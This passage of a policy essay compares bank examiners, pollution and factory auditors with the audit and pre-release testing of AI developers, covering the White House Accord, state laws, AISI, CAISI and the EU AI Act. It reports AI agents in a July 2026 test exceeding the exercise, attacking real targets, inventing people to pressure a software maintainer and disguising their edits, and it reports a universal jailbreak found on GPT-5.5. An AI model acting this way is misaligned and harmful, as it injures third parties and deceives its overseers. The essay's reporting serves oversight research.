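Dudley told the Senate that the New York Fed moved examiners to another institution after three to five years, long enough to understand a firm but not so long as to lose their independence. Rotation would have done little about the capture that Beim's informant saw within three weeks. Silva had never been an examiner before he went to Goldman, so long familiarity does not explain his team's caution. New teams can also be slow to act. Silicon Valley Bank's new team took months to make its first assessments while the bank got weaker.

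A second remedy is a waiting period. Federal law requires senior examiners to wait one year after leaving before they can work for a bank they examined. Beim thought such rules had too many loopholes and wanted to ban all regulators from working in the industry they had regulated until three years after they left. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, called for a lifetime ban on working for institutions that a regulator had overseen. Both proposals rest more on reasoning about incentives than on evidence. They could also make hiring harder at agencies that already struggle to keep people. Of those who started work in bank regulation in 1988, 88 per cent were still there three years later, compared with 64 per cent of those who started in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*.

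The Fed has also given more power to people who do not work at the bank. After the crisis it moved major decisions about the largest banks to a committee on which New York held three of 16 seats, compared banks with one another, and made examiners spend more time at headquarters. The alternation study gives this some indirect support, since federal examiners, who had less stake in the local economy, were stricter. But headquarters restrained Silva over Santander, and seeking agreement with Washington slowed the examiners in San Francisco. A second opinion is safer under the terms Segarra had offered to accept, which let reviewers overrule an examiner only in writing and after the finding is on file.

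### Lighter supervision since 2025

American supervisors became less demanding in 2025. The OCC and then the Fed told examiners to stop considering reputational risk, one of the few grounds on which Silva's team could have objected to a deal that was legal but shady. In October the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit warnings largely to practices that could materially damage a bank's finances or that broke the law. The Fed told its examiners that autumn to concentrate on material financial risks rather than procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. In January 2026 the OCC dropped small-bank examinations that the law did not require.

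Michelle Bowman, who took charge of supervision at the Fed in June 2025, argued that examiners had spent too much time on process and too little on the risks that make banks fail. She had a point, because the review of Silicon Valley Bank contains much the same criticism. But limiting warnings to material harm raises the burden of proof, which, according to the review, had slowed examiners down.

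Since November 2025 the Fed has counted a large bank's holding company as "well managed" even if one of its three ratings is deficient. Silicon Valley Bank's parent would have qualified under this rule in August 2022, seven months before the bank collapsed. Its rating was deficient for governance and satisfactory for capital and liquidity.

### Would the model work for AI?

Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown, professors at the Wharton School, argued in 2026 that oversight of advanced AI could draw on industries with established on-site reviews. Charnock and colleagues cite their paper in support of embedded assessments, but note that neither it nor similar papers explain what such assessments of AI developers should involve in practice.

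An evaluator inside an AI company would lack the authority of a bank examiner. Charnock and colleagues cite the statute behind on-site bank examinations, 12 U.S.C. 481, which lets examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs. A bank cannot end an examination by cancelling a contract. Its supervisors can issue orders and withdraw its deposit insurance, without which few banks could do business. An AI developer needs no comparable insurance or licence. Even with these powers, examiners were slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank, and an evaluator who has to rely on persuasion could well be slower.

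AI evaluators may have one advantage over bank examiners, who cannot publish their findings. METR, for example, could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic. The best argument for secrecy in banking is that bad news can itself destroy a bank. An AI developer may lose customers or investors after a bad report, but the report doesn't make its models more dangerous unless it reveals a weakness that attackers could use. AI companies have a good case for keeping such details and their trade secrets confidential, but a much weaker one for keeping an evaluator's overall verdict private.

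Banks can also seek out a more lenient regulator, and AI developers could do this more easily. Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, changed regulators in 2007 after one of its supervisors began to examine its property appraisals more closely and another criticised a risky type of mortgage. Countrywide had to change its legal status to switch, whereas a developer that hires its own evaluator can hire a different one the next year.

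## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit

The best evidence on how much an auditor's hope of repeat business affects its reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants that could pollute heavily must have an outside audit every year. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which they and the state's pollution regulator stopped some of those plants from choosing their own auditors.

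### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Under the ordinary system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

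The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. The researchers picked 233 at random to use a new system for two years, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor instead of the plant. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
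- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, and found widespread false reporting. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants were above the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent were. The auditors placed 73 per cent of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, which is low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

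Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of the job rather than from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also account for part of the difference in average pollution. Limiting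 the influence of the most extreme readings reduces that difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The regulator's enforcement habits explain this pattern fairly well. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. For plants over the limit but below one and a half times it, the regulator did so in under 10 per cent. Truthful audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to fear the regulator's response.

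The new system applied random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses together at every plant, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues doubted that the parts would work well alone. Auditors could take a higher fee and still file false readings if nobody checked them, and if plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. Reported pollution at these plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began, which is some separate evidence that the bonuses worked, but something else may have changed from one year to the next. Rotation evidently does little by itself, since auditors under the old system filed false readings despite the three-year limit.

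Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL is the research network the four economists belong to, so it has an interest in presenting the reform as a success. The plant still pays for its audit, but the price is fixed, and software now picks the auditor so that neither the plant nor the regulator can influence the choice. The experiment lasted only two years, though, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the people who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

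### Who paid for factory inspections

International brands also rely on private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of people at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified that it met a respected standard for working conditions. Locked emergency exits had trapped some of the victims.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers by one of the world's largest supplier-auditing firms, comparing audits of the same factory at different times. Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did (5.9 instead of an average of 6.5). They recorded 4 per cent fewer (about 6.2) when someone on the team had audited that factory before, after adjusting for factories'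 general tendency to improve from one audit to the next.

This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody chose at random who would pay or repeated the audits to find out how many violations there really were. The effects are also much smaller, possibly because the auditors always worked on behalf of a brand, even when the factory paid, so the audit firm also had to consider the brand's future business.

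Training made at least as much difference as who paid for the audit. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. A poorly trained independent auditor may therefore find fewer violations than a well-trained one paid by the factory.

Both studies concern small clients, and the largest AI developers would be very large ones. Credit ratings are a better guide to the problem of large clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could go elsewhere if they didn't get the top grade, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the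 companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### The White House Accord

American AI developers are about to hire auditors on terms that look more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and they agreed that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are also to set up internal safety teams by then. *White House says AI labs will hire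 auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan 2026) reports that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

The accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that misses the deadline will embarrass itself and annoy the White House, but it will not have broken a law. The accord also leaves open who may audit. A company could choose a research non-profit, an accounting firm or a consultancy that already works for it, and could switch auditors after an unwelcome report.

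The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Each company will therefore choose its auditor before anyone has settled part of what the auditor should check. Because the deadline is only four weeks after the announcement, most will probably hire firms they already know.

### Anthropic and Accenture

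On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to build an evaluation practice whose staff would work inside AI developers. Anthropic pays for the work, although it has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

No such pool exists yet for Anthropic to pay into, but a company can limit its own control over its auditor without one. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta put $130 million, meant to cover six years, into an irrevocable trust. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone can end one early. The board still depends on Meta to add money eventually, but Meta cannot respond to an awkward ruling by cancelling that year's fee. An AI developer could fund several years of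 evaluation in the same way and let trustees choose the evaluator.

Because Accenture is large, it can afford to lose one client's evaluation fee more easily than a small research group could. But it makes much of its money by helping businesses adopt new technology, including AI, so it may have other reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repair work to the companies they evaluate. They take the idea from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that stops financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

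An unpaid evaluator such as METR avoids these financial conflicts but still has to agree with the developer on what it may publish.

### Illinois and California

Two states have passed laws that each address a different half of the problem. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, will require annual audits of how large developers handle catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. The auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues found that the law names no authority to decide which auditors qualify. Much will depend on how "financially independent" is interpreted, because an auditor might own no shares in a developer and still rely on it for a large part of its income.

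California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, will let a state agency designate organisations as official verifiers if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. But no developer has to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

| Arrangement | Must the company have an audit? | Who decides which auditors qualify? | Who chooses the auditor? |
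|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat since 2015 | Yes, for plants making certain products | The state regulator | Software, at random |
| White House Accord | It has promised to, but no law requires it | Left open | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No named authority | The company |
| California SB 813 | No | A state agency | The company, if it wants one |

A developer could choose to hire a California-designated verifier for its Illinois audit, which would combine the strengths of both laws. But the developer would still be choosing its own auditor, and several designated firms might compete for the work. The official designation could even make a lenient report more valuable to the developer.

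A Connecticut law passed in May 2026 gives companies a reason to volunteer for verification. The state will select up to five verifiers for a pilot programme, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This should create more demand for verification than California's law does, but it also gives companies a financial reason to look for the verifier most likely to pass them. Bills in Congress would set up federal licensing for verifiers, though none has become law.

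### Levels of assurance and a common fund

A clean audit report may mean very little if the auditor saw only what the company chose to show. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence a report deserves. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At the second level, they get more confidential information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

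To reach the higher levels of assurance, auditors would need access to models' inner workings, training processes, records of computing use, internal decisions and staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They would also attach conditions to each finding so that it lapses when the system changes enough to make it unreliable. An honest verdict published in March could mislead readers by May, and a label giving its date and level of assurance would help prevent this, whoever paid for the audit.

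Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contract terms that stop companies shopping around for auditors, and for a waiting period when people move between developers and auditors in either direction. They want the field to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the accounting firms that audit American public companies.

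Kalkar and colleagues go further on shareholdings and payment. They would bar an evaluator from evaluating a developer if the evaluator or a close relative owns shares in it. Recusal is a better rule than disclosure alone, because a reader who learns that an evaluator has a stake in the company can't tell how much it affected the report. The rule would exclude many former employees of AI companies unless they sold their shares.

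Their main proposal is that AI companies should pay for evaluations but not choose the evaluators. The law would require companies to pay into a common fund, with fees based on the amount and complexity of the work. One public or independent body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees and assign the work. Neither companies nor evaluators would have any part in running the administrator. Evaluators would submit competing plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

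This proposal resembles the Gujarat reform. Part of the fund would pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto, and the oversight body would review a random sample of completed work. But Kalkar and colleagues would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages, with no bonus for favourable results or for finding more failures, whereas Gujarat paid bonuses for agreement with a second measurement. That works for chemicals in waste water because everyone accepts how to measure them. Two teams of AI evaluators can honestly disagree about what a model can do, and a bonus for agreeing might encourage them to copy each other.

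The proposal would also go further than American financial auditing, where companies still choose their own auditors. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions they describe don't exist yet. A legislature that wanted to start sooner could copy Gujarat's simpler version by requiring that auditors be paid a fixed fee and chosen at random from an approved list.

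Both papers were written partly by people who could gain from what they recommend. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, a product-testing company, all of which could get work if audits were required. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation to cover ordinary business uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks, which would create a much larger market for evaluators. They also recommend grants for shared evaluation methods, and two of them organise an initiative that provides such methods. The Gujarat results support both papers' arguments about conflicts of interest, so readers don't have to take those arguments on trust. The contributors' recommendations on how much auditing the world needs deserve more suspicion, as would the same advice from Accenture or any other firm that sells such services.

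### Are there enough auditors for strict rules?

Strict rules do more harm when few people can do the work. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were active in the study, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. But Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that in AI, the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. If a rule excludes half of these evaluators, the rest may be too busy or too inexperienced to find much. In the factory audits, better-trained teams recorded more violations, which suggests that this danger is real.

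Some rules would take up much more of this scarce expertise than others, and waiting periods would probably take up the most. Leading developers each release a new model about every two months on average, so someone who had to wait a year before becoming an auditor would miss about six releases by a typical developer. A rule on shareholdings would take up less, because an evaluator can sell the shares or let a colleague evaluate that company, although the smallest groups may not have a colleague to spare. Repeating a fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, would take time that evaluators could spend on new evaluations.

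Taking the choice of auditor away from the company does not exclude any firm from auditing. Suppose only four firms are qualified and one of them is lenient. A company that chooses its own auditor can hire the lenient firm every year, but under random assignment it would get that firm one year in four on average. The other three firms would also lose their reason to become more lenient, since leniency would no longer bring them clients.

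Duflo and colleagues accepted that audit firms' concern for their reputations can help keep reports reliable, but pointed out that recent American experience showed it was not enough, even in very concentrated markets. This weakens the case of defenders of the current system who might argue that a small market needs less protection because each firm has a valuable reputation to lose.

Random assignment has a practical drawback in AI, because a new auditor may need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments for complex settings. For example, a developer might have to keep the same auditor for three years, with no power to end the arrangement early or renew it afterwards. The auditor would have time to learn the systems and would not lose a renewal by writing a harsh report. It might also grow too comfortable with the developer, but returning auditors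 in the factory study recorded only 4 per cent fewer violations, which seems acceptable in exchange for auditors who understand the systems.

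## Government testing of AI models before release

Most auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit. Government testers of AI do not, but in Britain and the United States they still depend on developers to share unreleased models voluntarily.

### The British and American institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the government's science ministry. According to Marta Granados Hernández, a Google policy fellow writing for the think tank CEPA, the institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, which helped companies trust it. She also noted that it has no power to impose decisions on anyone. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to focus on crime and national security.

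The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, at about the same time. The institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

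The British institute has £360 million in government funding, while CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. The British figure probably covers several years, but the gap is still large. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work the president's AI plan assigns it.

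### What a testing agreement provides

Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with the safeguards weakened or removed. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who can't switch off the refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got round them. The American agreements also cover testing after release and testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

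Outside testers usually get black-box access, which means they can question the model and read its answers. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gave to possible words. White-box access lets them examine everything and retrain the model. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also gives them more secrets that they could leak. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a big jump in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the result.

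Testing periods are often short. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tests into three tiers in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks including checks and a report. If the results are worrying, experts spend another week or two trying to draw out what the model can do. The most thorough tests take several weeks and can include trials of whether people do a dangerous task better with the model's help. AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. Yet Charnock and colleagues noted that AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which by AISI's timetable is enough only for automated tests. Longer tests take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a launch.

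Testers who see unreleased models have to protect the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues list the usual precautions, including non-disclosure agreements and temporary accounts that show only what the job requires. After the tests, the developer decides whether to release the model. AISI thought the science was too young for an outside tester to certify a model as safe.

### Partner and independent check

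AISI calls itself both a "constructive partner" to developers and an independent verifier of their claims. It argues that a partner can help developers strengthen their safeguards, and that the public can believe an independent tester because the tester has no conflict of interest. Government testers can also use secret information that no developer has about weapons and cyberattacks.

An overseer can work well as both partner and adversary when a fault takes little work to fix. Granados Hernández wrote that AISI found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. OpenAI had good reason to welcome these findings, since the fixes took some engineering time and may have spared it a scandal. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, so that other evaluators can use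 the same methods.

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release. AISI was the only government body outside the United States given access to test it. Six days after Anthropic announced the model, AISI published its findings, including a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. This was quick and useful work, but it supported Anthropic's own reason for holding the model back, so the episode doesn't show how AISI would treat a finding that a developer wanted to keep quiet.

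AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that April put more strain on the partnership. AISI rated it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks, and it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI planned to sell a version to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests, in six hours.

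OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But AISI could not test the final version properly. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He gave OpenAI credit for allowing the tests and did not claim that the model was dangerous, but he objected that a private company had the final say.

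OpenAI's repair may well have worked, but AISI had no right to insist on a second test before the launch. An inspector who finds a serious fault normally gets to check the repair, and American nuclear inspectors do so even when the plant reports the fault itself.

### Late access, private results and mixed motives

Some developers were slow to let governments test their models before release. Several had agreed to do so at Bletchley Park, but in April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the British institute a model in time for such testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was hard to put into practice and that the company was working on it with the institute. The institute later carried out several such tests. Clark now calls third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", according to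 CEPA.

Outsiders learn much less about CAISI's results. Some of its 40 evaluations covered models that were still unreleased in May 2026, and some testing can take place in classified settings. The public can't tell how often CAISI found something serious or what the developer did about it. CAISI has a good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, because attackers could use them, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of serious faults it found or the number developers fixed before release.

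Governments have other interests in the companies they test. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI, and CAISI's agreements are partly meant to keep officials informed about international competition in AI. American agencies are also customers. In April 2026, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump said a defence deal with Anthropic was possible. The British government announced a partnership with Anthropic on AI in public services on the same day it renamed the institute.

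Nobody has shown that either institute softened a finding to help a supplier. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said that independent, rigorous measurement was essential to understanding the most advanced AI. But his agency answers to the commerce secretary. Transformer noted that before Fall's appointment, the department had reportedly chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, but reversed the decision during his onboarding. A tester can therefore be independent of companies and still depend closely on politicians.

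### The British testing incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven AI models. In 10 of those runs, AI agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

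AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's human maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real harm.

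GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs, and Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43, or about one in five. The Mythos 5 figure overstates how often the model would do this independently, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

AISI's own decisions made the incident possible. As a "trusted testing partner", it could turn off the filters developers use to block misuse, and it had given the agents open access to the internet to measure their full abilities. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

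AISI disclosed the incident itself on 4 August, a week after discovering it, and said it planned an independent review by METR. Anthropic replied that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to test such agents safely, and said it looked forward to working with AISI during the investigation. The same day, OpenAI disclosed a separate break-in during tests by its contractor Irregular, and stressed that those tests had used reduced safeguards, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

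The disclosure embarrassed AISI and both developers, so it is fair evidence that a partner can publish bad news. The evidence is imperfect because AISI had to warn GitHub, the website where the agents had been active, and the people they had contacted, so it could hardly have kept the incident secret for long. The incident also shows that testers with privileged access to dangerous models need someone to check how safely they work.

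### Pressure without a law in the United States

American developers came under much more pressure in 2026, although Congress had passed no law on testing. Amazon told the government about a way to bypass the safeguards on an Anthropic model, and the administration eventually imposed export controls, which restrict the supply of a technology to foreigners. OpenAI then negotiated with officials before it released GPT-5.6 widely. Axios reported that the government gave both companies' latest models the go-ahead before release, though the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release.

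Sam Altman called the negotiations "a very productive process", but other people described confusion. Government and industry had not agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be before officials should worry, and one person familiar with the events told Axios that an agreed severity scale might have prevented the export controls. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework, and the White House Accord that followed in September was also nonbinding.

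So a developer could refuse to let CAISI test its model, but it had reason to fear what another part of the government would do next. Officials had gained influence over releases without having to say what they would test or what result a company needed.

### What the EU can demand and what it has asked for

European Union law lets regulators demand access to AI models. The AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), and order the developer to reduce a risk (Article 93). Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. Article 101 allows fines of up to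 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the Act, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal tests and safeguards before requiring access to its model. This arrangement resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom and removal from the market near the top.

The Commission has started with mild enforcement. Mätzler, who represents developers in dealings with the AI Office, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision was "very cooperative" until August. On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for the makers of models that could pose risks across Europe. It also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier,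 said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. In an open letter, three European research and campaign groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the Act's most demanding rules relied on developers' own declarations, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Reliance on self-declaration also weakened international nuclear inspections in Iraq before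 1991.

The AI Office may not be ready to do much more. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Three American bills

In September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups told US Senate leaders in a letter that voluntary transparency would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". The coalition asked for compulsory, independent audits and for safety standards set by the government (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). By early December Congress had three serious proposals before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

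The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would go furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' abilities and require meaningful human oversight of its research. One sponsor, Sara Jacobs, said that "no industry gets to police itself", and the Republican, Celeste Maloy, said companies ought to show they had done their homework, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

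Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors thought this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave testing to independent verification organisations.

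| Arrangement | Must the developer accept testing? | Who does the testing? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain now | No | AISI | The developer |
| United States now | No, but refusing could be risky | CAISI | The developer, under pressure from the White House |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the AI Office requires it | The AI Office | The Commission |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary |
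| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent organisations | A regulator, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Independent organisations | The government, if the model is dangerous |

### Would a right of entry cost the testers goodwill?

Defenders of voluntary testing can cite Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic gave it to Britain's AISI, which had no legal powers, while the EU, which was about to gain legal powers, had to wait. But AISI had also spent more than two years testing models, had hired from the leading developers and belonged to a close intelligence ally of the United States. Any of these could explain Anthropic's choice.

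Friendly supervision didn't bring the EU much information either. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to Gao (高, 2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. That was in July, at the end of the period Mätzler called very cooperative.

A law could guarantee much of what testers now have to ask for. It could specify which version of the model they receive, how many weeks they have and what they may publish. It could also let them test the final version after a fix, which would have answered the main doubt about GPT-5.5. But it would be hard to write a law that made an engineer explain a strange result or mention a worry nobody had asked about. Beim found that confrontation got New York Fed examiners only the facts.

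Engineers probably would not stop talking to a tester just because the tester had a legal right to be there. Staff at nuclear plants and coal mines have confided in inspectors with legal powers, and at the mines they did so partly because of those powers. A right of entry might make some safety staff more willing to talk, since the company could no longer punish the tester by ending its access.

A power to block a release is more likely to damage goodwill. When AISI reports a jailbreak today, the developer loses some engineering time. Under the MONITOR Act, the same report could delay a lucrative launch, so the developer would have a reason to dispute the testing method and volunteer no information. Officials might also become more hesitant, because they would be blamed for a needless delay as well as for a disaster. The regulators overseeing Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank waited for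 more proof than they needed.

Lawmakers could keep the power but reduce this drawback by copying the NRC, which is lenient about some faults that companies report themselves. A developer who disclosed a flaw before the testers found it could fix it without starting the approval process again. The penalty for concealing a flaw would have to be heavier, because otherwise a developer could wait to see what the testers found.

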